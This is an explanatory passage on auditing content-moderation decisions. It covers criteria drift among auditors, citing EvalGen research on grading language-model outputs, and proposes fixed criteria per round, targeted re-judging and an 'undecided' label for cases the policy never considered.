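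### When grading changes the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they look at the examples they are judging, although audits assume that auditors do. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs and turn them into automatic tests. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but the grading also helped them work out what those criteria were. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira call this criteria drift.

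The same could easily happen in an audit. Suppose an auditor at first allows before-and-after photos of people who have lost weight. After seeing a dozen, the auditor decides the photos encourage eating disorders and starts to reject them. Disagreement with the labels rises, even though the managers have made no decision and the guideline is the same.

If such photos make up 3% of posts and the auditor's view changes halfway through the 410 posts, the expected number of disagreements is about 14, and the chance of an alarm is only about 37%. The result also mixes two standards, because the earlier photos count as agreements even though the auditor would now reject them.

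Showing the auditor some old posts again can reveal this, but choosing them at random is inefficient. If two of the 20 daily posts were repeats, only about one of the 41 repeats in a three-week audit would be such a photo. It is better to wait until the auditor starts rejecting a new kind of post, then have the auditor judge all the earlier posts of that kind again.

A stricter solution is to fix the written criteria at the start of each round. Auditors apply them throughout the round and note any rule they want to change. The managers then decide on the proposals, and auditors judge the affected posts again under the new version. This gives a clean measurement, but auditors have to make some decisions they no longer agree with. It also works only for criteria that people can put into words.

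Preventing auditors from changing their minds would be a mistake, because looking at real posts may be how the managers discover what their policy should be. But the policy could then depend on which posts they happened to see. To check for this, two managers could audit separate samples, write down their revised criteria and exchange samples. If they disagree about the same posts, they have a policy question to settle that more auditing by either of them will not answer.

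Sometimes auditors have no decision to measure against because the managers have never considered a case, such as an advertisement in which an AI-generated doctor recommends a diet. If an auditor has to choose between "allowed" and "forbidden", the answer may be close to a guess, and another auditor may guess differently. Audits should therefore offer "undecided" as a third answer and count it separately. If auditors mark 12 of 410 posts as undecided and ten of those show AI-generated doctors, the platform knows that its managers need to decide next whether to allow such posts.
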